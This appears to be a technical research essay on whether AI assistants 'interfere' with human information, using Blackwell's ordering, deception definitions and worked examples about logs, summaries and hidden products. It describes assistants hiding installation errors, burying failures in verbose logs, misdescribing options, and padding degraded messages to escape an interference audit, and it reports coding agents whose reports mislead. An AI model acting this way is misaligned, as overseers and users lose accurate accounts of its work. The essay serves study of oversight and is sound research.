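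Theorem 4.5 states that the assistant does not need to interfere at the action level if it has a free channel to the human that can carry everything it observes. In the software example, it could show the full list and note which of the ten versions are compatible. The human then has all the assistant's information, so the previous argument applies.

Emmons and colleagues note that a chat window may still not solve the problem, because reading messages takes time and effort and the human may not understand them. They do see a computational argument for open communication. Finding the best joint plan is extremely hard in general, but two parties who share all they know can plan as one decision maker with incomplete observations, which is probably easier. The paper's other two reasons for interfering arise when the human acts naively or makes mistakes.

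### Is interference ever necessary at the policy level?

Theorem 4.7 states that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level, even if it has private information and can't send messages. A classic result holds that information can't hurt a single decision maker, and Emmons and colleagues present the theorem as extending that result to cooperating parties.

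The proof again replaces a policy with a more informative one and has the human add the noise. At the action level, this process must end because there are finitely many actions. But an assistant can randomise with any probabilities, so there are infinitely many policies. Each one might have a more informative replacement, in which case the process would never end.

To avoid this, the proof uses the policy that leaves the human with the lowest average entropy about the state, out of all the policies for a given time step that belong to some optimal pair. Such a policy exists because average entropy varies continuously with the policy and the set of optimal policies is closed and bounded. No other policy in the set can be strictly more informative, because it would leave lower entropy. A policy outside the set also can't be more informative and have the same effects, because the human could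 add noise to that policy's signals and earn the optimal payoff, and the policy would then belong to the set.

Lower entropy alone doesn't prove that one source outranks another, but the proof only needs the reverse.

A policy chosen this way may still interfere at the action level. In an example from the paper's appendix, the human sees a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold outside, and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. The assistant has its own hints about the temperature and can overwrite the number with any other. Each overwrite interferes when we judge it alone, because the human would see the same number in any weather. But if the assistant chooses the number to encode what it knows, a human who knows the code can end up better informed.

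The last step of the proof has a gap. When the human adds noise, each signal has the right probability in each state, but how it correlates with what the assistant has seen may change. That correlation matters if the assistant also has to act later, so cooperating parties' signals have to be compared jointly.

For example, suppose the assistant has a log that is right 75% of the time. It can pass on the log's message, or give the human a separate log that is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors. Either way, the human sees only "success" or "failure". Each party must then say whether the installation worked, and they get 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. If the assistant passes on its own log's message, they get 0.75 on average, because both are right whenever that log is. With the separate log, they get at most 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 on average.

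In every optimal pair, the assistant therefore passes on its message, either directly or in reverse. But the separate log would have had the same effect on the state and given the human a strictly more informative signal, so passing on the message counts as interference at the policy level, and the theorem is false if we read the definition literally. Theorem 4.2 has a similar problem when the more informative action would leave the assistant with less information.

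One way to repair both results is to count everything the assistant has observed as part of the state, as the software example already does. The human's added noise then has to preserve the relationship between the two parties' signals, and two actions no longer have the same effect on the state if they leave the assistant with different information.

### Interference and deception

The calibration result that led Emmons and colleagues to avoid the word "deception" has a simple proof. A human who knows the assistant's policy can treat the assistant as part of the environment, like an unreliable instrument, and use Bayes' rule as if they were alone. The result also holds if the assistant changes its policy between rounds, provided the human knows how it changes. A human who is unsure of the policy can also be calibrated, as long as the probabilities they give to the possible policies are calibrated.

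Some definitions of deception would still count a calibrated person as deceived. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate one that Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023. One agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. The first agent intentionally causes the second's decision.
2. The second agent believes the claim, and the claim is false.
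3. The first agent does not believe the claim.

Ward's definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would act differently if it had observed that the claim is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning it would accept the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

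*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this definition to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

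In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. The opponent knows this policy, and after a defence they correctly put the chance that the signaller is weak at 10%. But they hold back just as they would if they had observed that the signaller was strong, so by Ward's definition they believe it is strong. This belief is false when the signaller is weak. The signaller also meets the condition on intention, because a weak signaller would rather retreat, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2, if the opponent were certain not to attack. So Sahbane and colleagues count the opponent as deceived whenever the signaller is weak.

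The difference arises because Ward's definition treats belief as all or nothing. In the logging problem, a human with a blank screen thinks there is a 50% chance that the installation succeeded and doesn't run the experiment. They would do the same if they had seen the installation fail, so by Ward's definition they believe that it failed, and half the time they are wrong. Whether the assistant has deceived them in those cases depends on its intentions. Hiding the log to keep the experiment from running would meet the condition on intent, but simply leaving logging off might not.

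Interference requires that the assistant had an equally good alternative, but it requires neither a false belief nor an intention. In the war game, the weak signaller deceives its opponent without interfering. The opponent learns nothing from the signal, but the signaller had no equivalent way of revealing its type, because defending and retreating give it different payoffs. An assistant that removes incompatible software versions does take interfering actions, but it doesn't deceive the human, who is right to expect that a version picked from the list will work.

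The two concepts also overlap. Starace and colleagues point out that deception under Ward's definition can work through true statements or strategic omissions as well as lies. An assistant that hides errors so that the human will run a doomed experiment can meet both definitions.

### How much depends on knowing the policy?

Both the policy-level definition and the result about calibration assume that the human knows how the assistant chooses its actions. Users of real assistants seldom know this in any detail.

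Suppose the assistant hides every installation error, but the human isn't sure whether it does. They give probability *q* to a policy of hiding all errors, and 1 − *q* to a policy of showing them all. When no error appears, they calculate that the installation worked with probability

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1/(1 + *q*).

With the usual payoffs, the human then makes the following choices.

| Probability given to hiding (*q*) | Belief that the installation worked | Expected payoff from running | Decision | Actual average payoff |
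|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | Run | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.73 | Run | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 71% | 0.14 | Run | −0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | Don't run | 0 |

The information structure is the same in every row, so Blackwell's ordering ranks all four cases equally, even though only the human in the last row avoids a loss. The human in the third row would be calibrated across many assistants if 40% of them hid errors, but that doesn't help them with this one.

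The same uncertainty can shape what an assistant learns from human feedback. In experiments by Lang and colleagues, the assistant switched from hiding errors to logging normally once the human was suspicious enough of a missing message. The switch happened at the threshold their theory predicted. They call a policy *deceptively inflating* if it makes the human overestimate its results more than the policy that is best for the human does, and looks better to the human than that policy.

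Lang and colleagues also prove that the incentive to hide errors would disappear if the human knew the policy and reasoned perfectly. The payoff that the human believed the policy earned would then, on average, equal its true payoff, so hiding errors could not make the policy look better. Such a human could even give correct feedback without observing anything, by working out how well the policy performs. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and none of their other results depend on them. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, Emmons's thesis at Berkeley, covers both this work and the work on interference, but what the human knows about the assistant is very different in the two.

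A person who doesn't know the policy may be unable to get the information that the policy-level definition counts. Suppose the filtered software list shows three versions. A human who knows the rule is certain that each of them works. One who mistakes it for the full list gives each version only a four in seven chance, since all they know is that at least one of the three is compatible. If installing a version carries no penalty, both will install one of the three and succeed. But if the penalty were 0.7, only the human who knew the rule would install one. An auditor who finds no interference at the policy level therefore still has to check whether the people using the assistant know its rule.

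## Does the criterion suit people who cannot use everything they are shown?

Blackwell's theorem compares sources by what an ideal reader can do with them. That reader takes in every detail without effort, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the best action. For other readers, the comparison can wrongly treat a helpful simplification as a loss of information, and can show no loss when an assistant puts an important fact where nobody will find it.

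### A manual and a summary

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the first mistake with a human who must choose between two flags (settings) for a command. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with all four combinations equally likely. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives both values, or a short summary, which lists only the better flag.

The summary is a garbling of the manual, because anyone with the manual could produce it by leaving out the values. An ideal human picks the better flag with either page and gets 4 on average, so the extra detail doesn't help them in this decision.

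The human in the example is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones but make more errors when options are close in value. They choose each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected payoff), where β measures how rational they are. If the better flag is worth *g* and the other is worth 0, they pick the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*g*)).

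Suppose β is 1. With the summary, the human expects the better flag to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time, for an average payoff of 3.93. With the manual, they pick the better flag 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average payoff of 3.86. The summary is better for this human even though it is less informative, but an assistant that shows the summary still counts as interfering at both the action level and the policy level.

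| Rationality (β) | Average payoff with the manual | Average payoff with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.25 | 3.26 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The summary is better than the manual only when β is above about 0.77, so it suits the *more* rational humans. Its advantage is at most about 0.09, while the manual's can reach 0.34. An assistant that overestimates the human's rationality can therefore lose more than one that underestimates it.

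Emmons and colleagues say that a long manual is easier to misinterpret, but their calculation doesn't include length. The human understands both pages perfectly and makes mistakes only when choosing. The example is evidence that detail can make a choice worse, but not that long documents are hard to read.

### When does extra detail hurt?

When the better flag is worth *g*, the human's average payoff is *g*/(1 + e^(−β*g*)). Plotted against *g*, this curve bends upwards while β*g* is below about 2.4 and downwards after that. The manual replaces an expected value of 4 with either 1 or 7. By Jensen's inequality, this raises the average payoff if the curve bends upwards over the whole range from 1 to 7, and lowers it if the curve bends downwards over that range. The curve bends upwards there when β is 0.1, so the manual is better, and downwards when β is 3, so the summary is better.

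Learning that a lot is at stake helps a human who chooses almost at random. It does little for a human who would nearly always choose correctly from the summary, and that human becomes careless on learning that only 1 is at stake.

Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of each half of this result for a single decision. When β is close enough to zero, extra information never lowers the average payoff. When β is large enough, information that changes how far ahead the best action is, but never which action is best, lowers the average payoff. (The printed statement of this second result, Proposition E.2, reverses the inequality, but the proof establishes the version given here.) If the information can change which action is best, a sufficiently rational human is better off with it.

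The human's choices depend on β multiplied by the payoffs, so dividing every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. We therefore can't say that a person needs summaries without knowing the stakes.

Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, consider a wider class of people. In their setting, an experimenter collects data for someone else, such as a regulator, whose way of acting on it is fixed. Suppose there are finitely many states and the person's action depends only on the correct posterior. Then more information never hurts, whichever sources we compare, if and only if the person's average payoff is a convex function of that posterior. An ideal person always meets this condition, but a Boltzmann-rational one may not.

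They also split the experimenter's expected loss into two parts, the loss that would remain if an ideal person used the data and the extra loss because the actual person doesn't use it ideally. Blackwell's ordering covers only the first part, which in the flags example is the same for both pages, since an ideal person gets 4 with either. At β = 1, the second part is 0.14 for the manual and 0.07 for the summary.

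Replacing the ordering with another measure of uncertainty would not solve this. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that, when the condition fails, some comparisons come out differently than they would for any ideal person, whatever that person's payoffs. An assistant would need a model of how the human actually decides. If it is unsure which model is right, it can choose the source with the best average result across the plausible models, or the best worst-case result, as Iqbal and Rainforth suggest.

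### People who misread evidence

A person may also choose well but update badly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example that we can apply to the installation. Suppose running the experiment gains 20 if the installation worked and loses 30 if it failed, so the human should run it when *p* exceeds 0.6. As before, half of all installations work.

A detailed log has three equally common messages, after which *p* should be 0, 0.625 or 0.875. A simpler log merges the last two into one message, after which *p* should be 0.75. An ideal human runs the experiment after every message except the first and earns 5 on average with either log.

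Now suppose the human underreacts, moving only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. After the merged message they put *p* at 0.625, so they run the experiment and still earn 5. With the detailed log, they put *p* at about 0.56 after the middle message and 0.69 after the last one, so they run the experiment only after the last message and earn 4.58. The simpler log is better for this human, even though it is a garbling of the detailed one.

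Someone who *overreacts* can do worse still. If a message should raise *p* to 0.56 but they raise it to 0.63, they run the experiment and lose almost 2 on average each time the message appears, so they would have been better off seeing no message. Whitmeyer notes that this can't happen to people who underreact, because at worst they do what they would have done anyway. Removing a log entirely therefore never helps an underreacting human, though simplifying it can.

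Whitmeyer's main result is that few ways of updating preserve Blackwell's ranking. He considers rules that distort the correct posterior in the same way whatever source it came from. Among these, Bayes' rule is the only one for which a more informative source is never worse and a strictly more informative one is always better for some decision. If there are three or more states and the distortion is continuous, the only other rule for which more information never hurts is to ignore all evidence and hold one fixed belief.

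### People with other preferences

Even someone who updates correctly may not want to maximise expected payoff. Wakker (1988) shows in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that people will sometimes turn down free information if they violate *independence*, the principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which of the two a person prefers.

For example, suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but prefers a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of getting nothing mixed into both options, so these preferences violate independence. Now suppose we offer this person the first choice, but it counts only if an event with a 25% chance occurs. If they find out beforehand that the event has occurred, they will take the certain $30, which gives them a 25% chance of $30 overall.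 If they have to choose without knowing, they will take the gamble, which gives them a 20% chance of $45 overall. They prefer the 20% chance of $45, so they would rather not find out whether the event has occurred before choosing.

Wakker takes this as an argument for independence, because he thinks free information should always be welcome. Safra and Sulganik (1995), in *On the Nonexistence of Blackwell's Theorem-Type Results with General Preference Relations*, show that for many kinds of added information, some decision maker with such preferences would reject it.

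Wakker thinks we should include ordinary reasons for avoiding information, such as the effort of absorbing it, in the model of the decision rather than give up the principle. If we do this in an assistance game, two pages that take different amounts of effort to read no longer count as equivalent. Then, as with the phone book, neither withholding a useful manual that takes a minute to read nor showing a summary instead of a long manual would count as interference.

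### Burying an error

As with the verbose logs mentioned earlier, adding text never lowers a source's rank, so an assistant can make a log unreadable without interfering.

Suppose a log shows one error line after every failure and none after a success. The assistant adds ten thousand routine lines, and the human now notices the error only 30% of the time. With the usual payoffs (+1 for a run that works and −2 for one that fails), the short log was worth 0.5. A human who knows how often they miss the error puts *p* at 0.59 when they don't see one, so they never run the experiment and get 0. A human who thinks they would have noticed an error runs the experiment whenever they don't see one, and loses 0.2 on average. Blackwell's ordering still ranks the long log as equal to the short one, or higher if the routine lines contain anything new.

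One correction is to treat what the human *notices* as the signal, rather than what appears on the screen. The human then receives an error message after 30% of failures instead of all of them, which is a garbling, so the signal ranks lower in the ordering. The auditor would have to measure how often people notice the error, which depends on the readers as well as the assistant. But this correction doesn't help with the manual, because the human there notices everything.

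### Usable information

A more general approach is to measure only the information that a particular reader can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. They define the usable information that a signal X gives about a fact Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

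Here H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average error any rule in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average error achievable in V without X. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the rule gave to the true answer. If V contains every possible rule, the measure equals mutual information.

An encrypted message has as much mutual information with a fact as the original text does, because someone with unlimited computation could decode it. But it has almost no usable information for a reader who can't decode it. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, although processing a signal can't increase its mutual information with anything.

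The same effect appears in the earlier example, where the installation works exactly when the driver version matches the machine. Suppose a hurried human sees both versions but bases their prediction on only one. The two versions together carry 1 bit about the installation, but this human can use none of it. If the assistant replaces them with "match" or "no match", the human no longer sees the versions but gains 1 usable bit. Burying an error can also reduce usable information. If the human reads only the first 50 lines of a log, moving the error from line 1 to line 900 reduces the usable information from 1 bit to 0.

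Xu and colleagues also prove that usable information can be estimated from samples with a known margin of error if V is not too complex. But someone has to choose V, and the result may change if the reader is an expert or has a search tool.

The measure also assumes that the reader applies the best rule in V and can ignore the signal if it doesn't help. Usable information is therefore never negative, even for a person who overreacts to the signal and would do better without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a version for single cases can be negative, which means that the reader would have predicted that case better without the signal. Neither version solves the problem with the manual, because both pages give the human 1 usable bit about which flag is better, but the payoffs still differ.

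*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a reader can get from one source beyond what another already provides. This could keep an auditor from counting facts the human already knows, which the basic definition of interference counts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computation can extract from data. By design, it doesn't account for whether that structure is relevant to any particular task, so an auditor who wants to know whether the human can still find the error needs a measure tied to that question.

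### Ignoring what the assistant's choice reveals

The human may understand the log but overlook what the assistant's behaviour reveals. Garber and colleagues study this in off-switch games where the human decides whether to approve an action without considering why the assistant asked, and the assistant responds optimally. Giving the human more information can then lower the payoff, although giving the assistant more still can't.

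We can show this by changing only the payoffs in the file deletion game, where the human sees the operating system's version and the assistant sees the type of code.

| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +5 | −3 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2.0 | +4 | +4 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version. Averaged over both types, running the code is slightly harmful on version 1 and helpful on version 2, so the human approves only on version 2. The assistant runs type A code without asking and asks the human about type B code. The average payoff is (5 + 0 + 4 + 4)/6, or about 2.17.

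If the human sees the full version number, they also approve on version 1.0, where the code gains 1 on average across both types. But the assistant needs their approval only for type B code, which loses 3 on that version, so the average payoff falls to 10/6, or about 1.67. A human who realised that every request was about type B would refuse on version 1.0 and keep the higher payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that an assistant may therefore prefer to give an unaware human less information.

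### Misdescribing a choice to learn a preference

Communication can also fail when the assistant needs to learn something from the human. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a human chooses between two machines to run a job on, and later the assistant has to choose a machine for them. The human cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its CPU is made by Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference.

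Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines, one of each brand. The assistant can describe them accurately or make one look like a GPU machine. The human gets a payoff of 1 for picking their preferred brand now, and 10 if the assistant later picks the type they prefer. Assume all preferences are equally likely.

| What happens | Average payoff now | Average payoff later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
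| The assistant describes the machines accurately and the human picks their favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant makes one machine look like a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The assistant is accurate and the human uses their choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The human picks their favourite and states their preference separately | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, the human might pick the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs", whatever its brand. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because the human and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand. If the human picks the machine they like best, the assistant does better by misdescribing the choice, which is interference at both levels. Emmons and colleagues prove that neither party needs to do anything like this if both can send messages freely. They add that asking the human is reasonable for a single decision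 but may become a burden over many.

The criterion flags both this false description and the helpful summary, but the summary contains nothing false, and the human could see the manual later without feeling misled. Someone who found out about the fake GPU machine might well object, even though it served their stated preferences. The model's payoff doesn't include that objection, so a higher payoff alone is not a good reason to overrule the criterion for the false description.

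### Hiding products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated how an assistant should weigh what it can communicate by hiding things against what the human loses. A human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first attribute of each product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some of them. The assistant can hide products, which the human then never picks. The human is Boltzmann-rational and judges the remaining products only by the first attribute.

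The simulation ran 30,000 trials for each setting and compared assistants that each hide a fixed number of products. The best products to hide are those with the lowest second attribute, counting any value the assistant can't see as 0.5.

When the assistant could see two of the second attributes and the human chose almost at random (β = 0.01), the assistant did best by hiding four products, leaving only one to choose. As the human became more rational, the loss from hiding products grew, because the human could have judged the hidden options well. An assistant with no private information lowered the payoff with each product it hid. With more private information, hiding more products became worthwhile, but only up to a point.

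We can calculate the extreme cases exactly. The table compares a human who picks at random with one who always picks the visible product with the highest first attribute.

| Products hidden | Random human, assistant sees 2 | Best visible pick, assistant sees 0 | Best visible pick, assistant sees 2 | Best visible pick, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
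| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

For the random human, the whole gain comes from having fewer options. The payoff would be the same if the assistant described all five products but allowed only one to be bought. This part of the experiment is therefore about who should make the choice, and gives little evidence about how much information people can handle. The flag example tests that better because the human can still choose either flag.

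### Experiments with real readers

Experiments on people who read AI summaries suggest that both kinds of mistake matter in practice. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read plain-language summaries, some written by humans and others generated by an AI that they could also question. The AI summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398, and readers understood more with them. We can't credit the gain to shorter text alone, because readers could also ask the AI questions.

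The survey *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which people with strong comprehension skills understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. In the flag example, by contrast, the summary helps the more rational humans, perhaps because that summary leaves out only what the decision doesn't need. Etkin and colleagues suggest that AI summaries often omit critical details.

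Readers may also be unable to tell when this has happened. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is still the main problem with AI summaries of clinical notes and is harder to detect than invented content. Asking people whether a summary helped is not a reliable test either. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, summaries did not save physicians a statistically significant amount of time in answering questions about patients, but 87.5% of them said the tool would improve speed. The study suggests that its questionnaire may have underestimated the benefits in everyday work, where physicians return to the same record many times.

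A summary can influence people even when it adds no information. In the experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), some participants saw an AI summary above a page of search results. The summary drew only on the headlines and snippets already on the page, so under Blackwell's ordering the page is equally informative with or without it. The summaries still affected participants' attitudes, although reading times did not differ significantly.

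An assistant could show a summary and keep the full record one click away. The two together are at least as informative as the record alone, so the criterion would not count this as degradation. But it protects readers only if they open the record. In research described in Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research*, students treated AI summaries as the main text and only occasionally went back to the original. Skipping the record would not harm the human choosing between two flags, but a physician who did so could miss an allergy that the summary left out.

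## Which losses does the criterion leave undecided?

An assistant can replace the fact a human needs with a different one. The old and new signals are then usually incomparable, so Blackwell's ordering does not count the change as a loss.

### A server name instead of a result

Suppose the installation runs on server A or server B, chosen at random, and the log shows whether it worked. The assistant replaces the log message with the name of the server, whether or not the installation worked. With the usual payoffs, the human's average payoff drops from 0.5 to 0, as it would with a blank screen.

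There are now four states, one for each combination of result and server, and neither signal contains any noise. *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) explains that a noise-free signal sorts the states into groups, one for each message. One such signal is at least as informative as another exactly when its groups subdivide the other's. The result message groups the states by result and the server name groups them by server, so neither grouping subdivides the other. A human who already knows that the installation ran on server A learns the state from the result message and nothing from the server name. The reverse is true for a human who already knows that the installation failed.

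Most pairs of noise-free signals are unranked in this way. With four states, there are 15 such signals, one for each way of grouping the states. If we set aside the signal that reveals everything and the one that reveals nothing, the other 13 form 78 pairs, 60 of which are unranked.

It matters that the assistant replaces both messages. If it replaced only the failure message, a human who knew this could tell from any server name that a failure had occurred and where. The new log would then be strictly more informative than the old one.

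### Swapping one kind of error for another

Suppose the assistant replaces the earlier report P, which misses half the failures, with report Q, which shows an error after half the successes. The human does better with Q if a failed run loses more than 1, and worse if it loses less.

An auditor who doesn't know the cost of a failed run has no good reason to call this swap a loss or a gain. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) takes the same view of medical classification, where the better source of beliefs can depend on how likely a disease must be before a doctor intervenes. It describes the absence of a "context-free ranking" as the correct conclusion, not a limitation.

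That defence is less convincing for the server name. We know the human is about to decide whether to run the experiment, and the server name doesn't help with that decision. The criterion leaves the two signals unranked only because of other decisions, which this human may never face.

### What else could the assistant have shown?

Under the action-level definition of Emmons and colleagues, showing the server name is interference only if the assistant had a strictly more informative option with the same effects. Whether it counts as interference therefore depends on all the options the assistant had. In the table below, every option has the same effect on the world and on the immediate payoff, and the state includes the amount of free disk space.

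| What the assistant could show | Showing only the result | Showing only the server |
|---|---|---|
| Result or server | Not interference | Not interference |
| Result, server, or both | Interference | Interference |
| Result, server, or result with disk space | Interference | Not interference |
| Result, server, or server with disk space | Not interference | Interference |

In the first two rows, the useful message and the useless one get the same verdict. In the third row, only the useful message counts as interference, because the assistant could have added the disk space to it.

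The same applies to P and Q. An assistant that could show both reports interferes if it shows only one. But if their errors are independent given the state, having both reports is worth no more than having the better one when the human is choosing between two actions. An assistant that knew the cost of a failed run could show the better report and leave the human no worse off in this decision, but it would still be interfering.

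An assistant can also keep a degraded message from counting as interference by adding other information to it. Suppose it can show either a message that always gives the correct result or one that is right only 60% of the time. Showing the unreliable message is interference. But if the unreliable message also names the server, and the assistant can't add the name to the perfect one, showing the unreliable message is no longer interference, because nobody could work out the server from the result. Even a guess at the server that is right 51% of the time would be enough. Random characters would not be, since anyone could produce them without knowing the state. An assistant trained only to avoid interference under this definition could learn to add trivia to its worst messages.

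Whether a message counts as interference also depends on the design of the interface. If a developer limits the assistant to a one-line status message, many of the more informative options disappear, and messages that used to count as interference no longer do, even though the human sees no more than before.

### Long reports and short messages

When an assistant can write any amount without any drawback, almost every summary counts as interference. Emmons and colleagues mention assistants that search the web and return only summaries. If such an assistant could attach the pages it read without changing anything else, returning the summary alone would be interference, however good the summary was.

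Measurements of coding agents suggest how widely this would apply. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about what had happened in 37 recorded programming tasks, such as which tests had failed. A language model answering these questions scored 52.0% using only the agents' reports, 73.6% using everything visible in the terminal, and 92.7% using the full record. The gap between the reports and the full record was still 36.1 percentage points on questions that two other language-model raters both judged relevant to supervision.

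If the agents could have attached the full record without extra effort, every report that left out part of it would count as interference, including the best ones, so the criterion couldn't separate careless agents from careful ones. Tosato found that, when agents left files unread, the share of runs with a misleading final response ranged from 59% to 96% depending on the model. An honest response that listed the unread files would also count as interference if it left out anything else the agent could have included.

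When space is limited, the problem is the opposite. Xu and colleagues also had a model that could see the full record rewrite the reports without changing their total length. The score rose by about eight points, so the original reports had not made the best use of their space. But a rewrite usually has to drop some facts to make room for others. If it drops even one that the reader can't infer, the criterion doesn't rank the two reports, and the original doesn't count as interference even though a better report of the same length was possible.

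The verdict can therefore depend on whether we count the extra reading time as a drawback, as with the long manual, or ignore it.

Checking whether a report mentions each event would not solve this. In a sample of the facts missing from the reports, one human annotator estimated that 55% of the gap came from events the reports mentioned in too little detail, and another estimated 59%. Adding a bare mention of an event made no detectable difference to the score, but adding evidence about it raised the score by 18.9 points.

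### Which facts count as the state?

We could settle the server name case by counting only the result, so that the only states are "worked" and "failed". Each server name is as likely when the installation worked as when it failed, so it is no more informative than a blank screen, and replacing the result message with it is a strict loss. The loss would still be strict if the server name were a clue to the result. If 80% of installations on server A worked and only 20% of those on server B did, the server name would be equivalent to the earlier 80% log, which is less informative than a perfect log.

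Other choices of state give other verdicts on the same replacement.

| Facts included in the state | Effect of replacing the result with the server name |
|---|---|
| Result and server | Unranked |
| Result only | Strict loss |
| Server only | Strict gain |
| Neither, if both are unrelated to the state | No change |

If only the result matters, the perfect result message also remains at least as good whatever else the human can see. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) show in *Comparisons of Signals* that one signal is at least as valuable as another, regardless of a person's preferences and other sources, exactly when each of its messages either reveals the state or refines the other signal's message. A message refines another if it conveys everything the other does and possibly more. A perfect result message meets this condition because it always reveals the state, which here is the result.

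Noisy logs often fail this stricter test. For example, a human who already has the 90% log gains more from the separate 82% monitor than from a second copy of that log, even though Blackwell's ordering ranks the log above the monitor.

Someone still has to choose which facts count, and a human who must log in to the right server to run the experiment would want the server included. An example from Rauh and colleagues shows why it isn't safe to include only what the human would need to know to act perfectly. In the earlier choice between running the experiment and attempting a repair, a human who knew whether the installation had worked could get the highest possible payoff in every state by running the experiment after a success and attempting a repair after a failure. The even and uneven logs are equally informative about whether the installation worked, but the human still earns more with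 the even log. Rauh and colleagues explain that when information is incomplete, it matters how a source mixes up the finer states, even if perfect knowledge of the coarser ones would be enough.

We can safely merge two states if every available action has the same payoff in both. So we can leave out the server when the only question is whether to run the experiment, but we can't merge repairable failures with those beyond repair. To apply this test, though, we need to know the human's possible actions and payoffs, which Blackwell's ordering was supposed to make unnecessary. Merging states can also make the ranking depend on the prior, because the chance of seeing an error given "a failure" depends on how common each kind of failure is.

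### Is every fact relevant to something?

If we instead include every fact in the state, Blackwell's ordering can't distinguish information that is relevant in the ordinary sense from information that isn't. Any fact is useful for some payoff, since a person could always bet on it, and in the ordering a bet on the server's name counts as much as the decision about the experiment. We could exclude the bet by restricting the range of decisions, but then our restriction would determine what is relevant, and we could apply a similar one to other measures of information.

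The best reply is that covering every decision is useful when we don't know what the human wants. McIver and colleagues argue this for computer security, where the same ordering compares how much programs reveal about a secret such as a password. A defender doesn't know what an attacker already believes or is trying to do. The attacker might want the whole secret, one part of it, or a value close to it, and might have one guess or several. McIver and colleagues argue that developers need a comparison that holds in all these cases to improve software step by step using rules that work in every context. An assistant may be just as unsure what its user will need next week, when the name of the server could turn out to matter.

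The two fields can treat an unranked pair differently, however. A security developer who can't show that a new version reveals no more than the old one has no guarantee that it is safe, so the missing ranking counts against the change. Under the definition of Emmons and colleagues, a missing ranking means there is no interference. An auditor could adopt the stricter rule and accept a replacement only if the new report is at least as informative as the old one. The auditor would then reject both the server name and the swap from P to Q, but would also reject replacing the server name with the result, which is what the human in the first case needs.

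The reply is also weaker when the human's purpose is fairly clear. If the human has already prepared the experiment and is waiting for the installation, the assistant has good evidence that the result matters more than the server, but Blackwell's ordering does not take that evidence into account.

### With the assistant or without it?

The definition compares what the assistant showed with what it could have shown. We could instead compare it with what the human would have seen without the assistant. An assistant that adds a lot of information and hides a little can count as degrading the human's information under the first baseline and improving it under the second.

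Suppose ten separate facts about an installation matter. Without the assistant, the human would see two of them. The assistant knows all ten and could report them all with no downside, but it leaves something out.

| What the assistant leaves out | Compared with no assistant | Compared with the best available report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | More informative | No interference |
| One of the eight facts only it knows | More informative | Interference |
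| One of the two facts the human would have seen | Unranked | Interference |
| All ten facts | Less informative | Interference |

Comparing with no assistant is too lenient in the second row, because the missing fact might be that the assistant switched off a security check to get the installation to work. Comparing with the best available report catches the omission, but the verdict is the same whether the assistant leaves out one minor fact or all ten.

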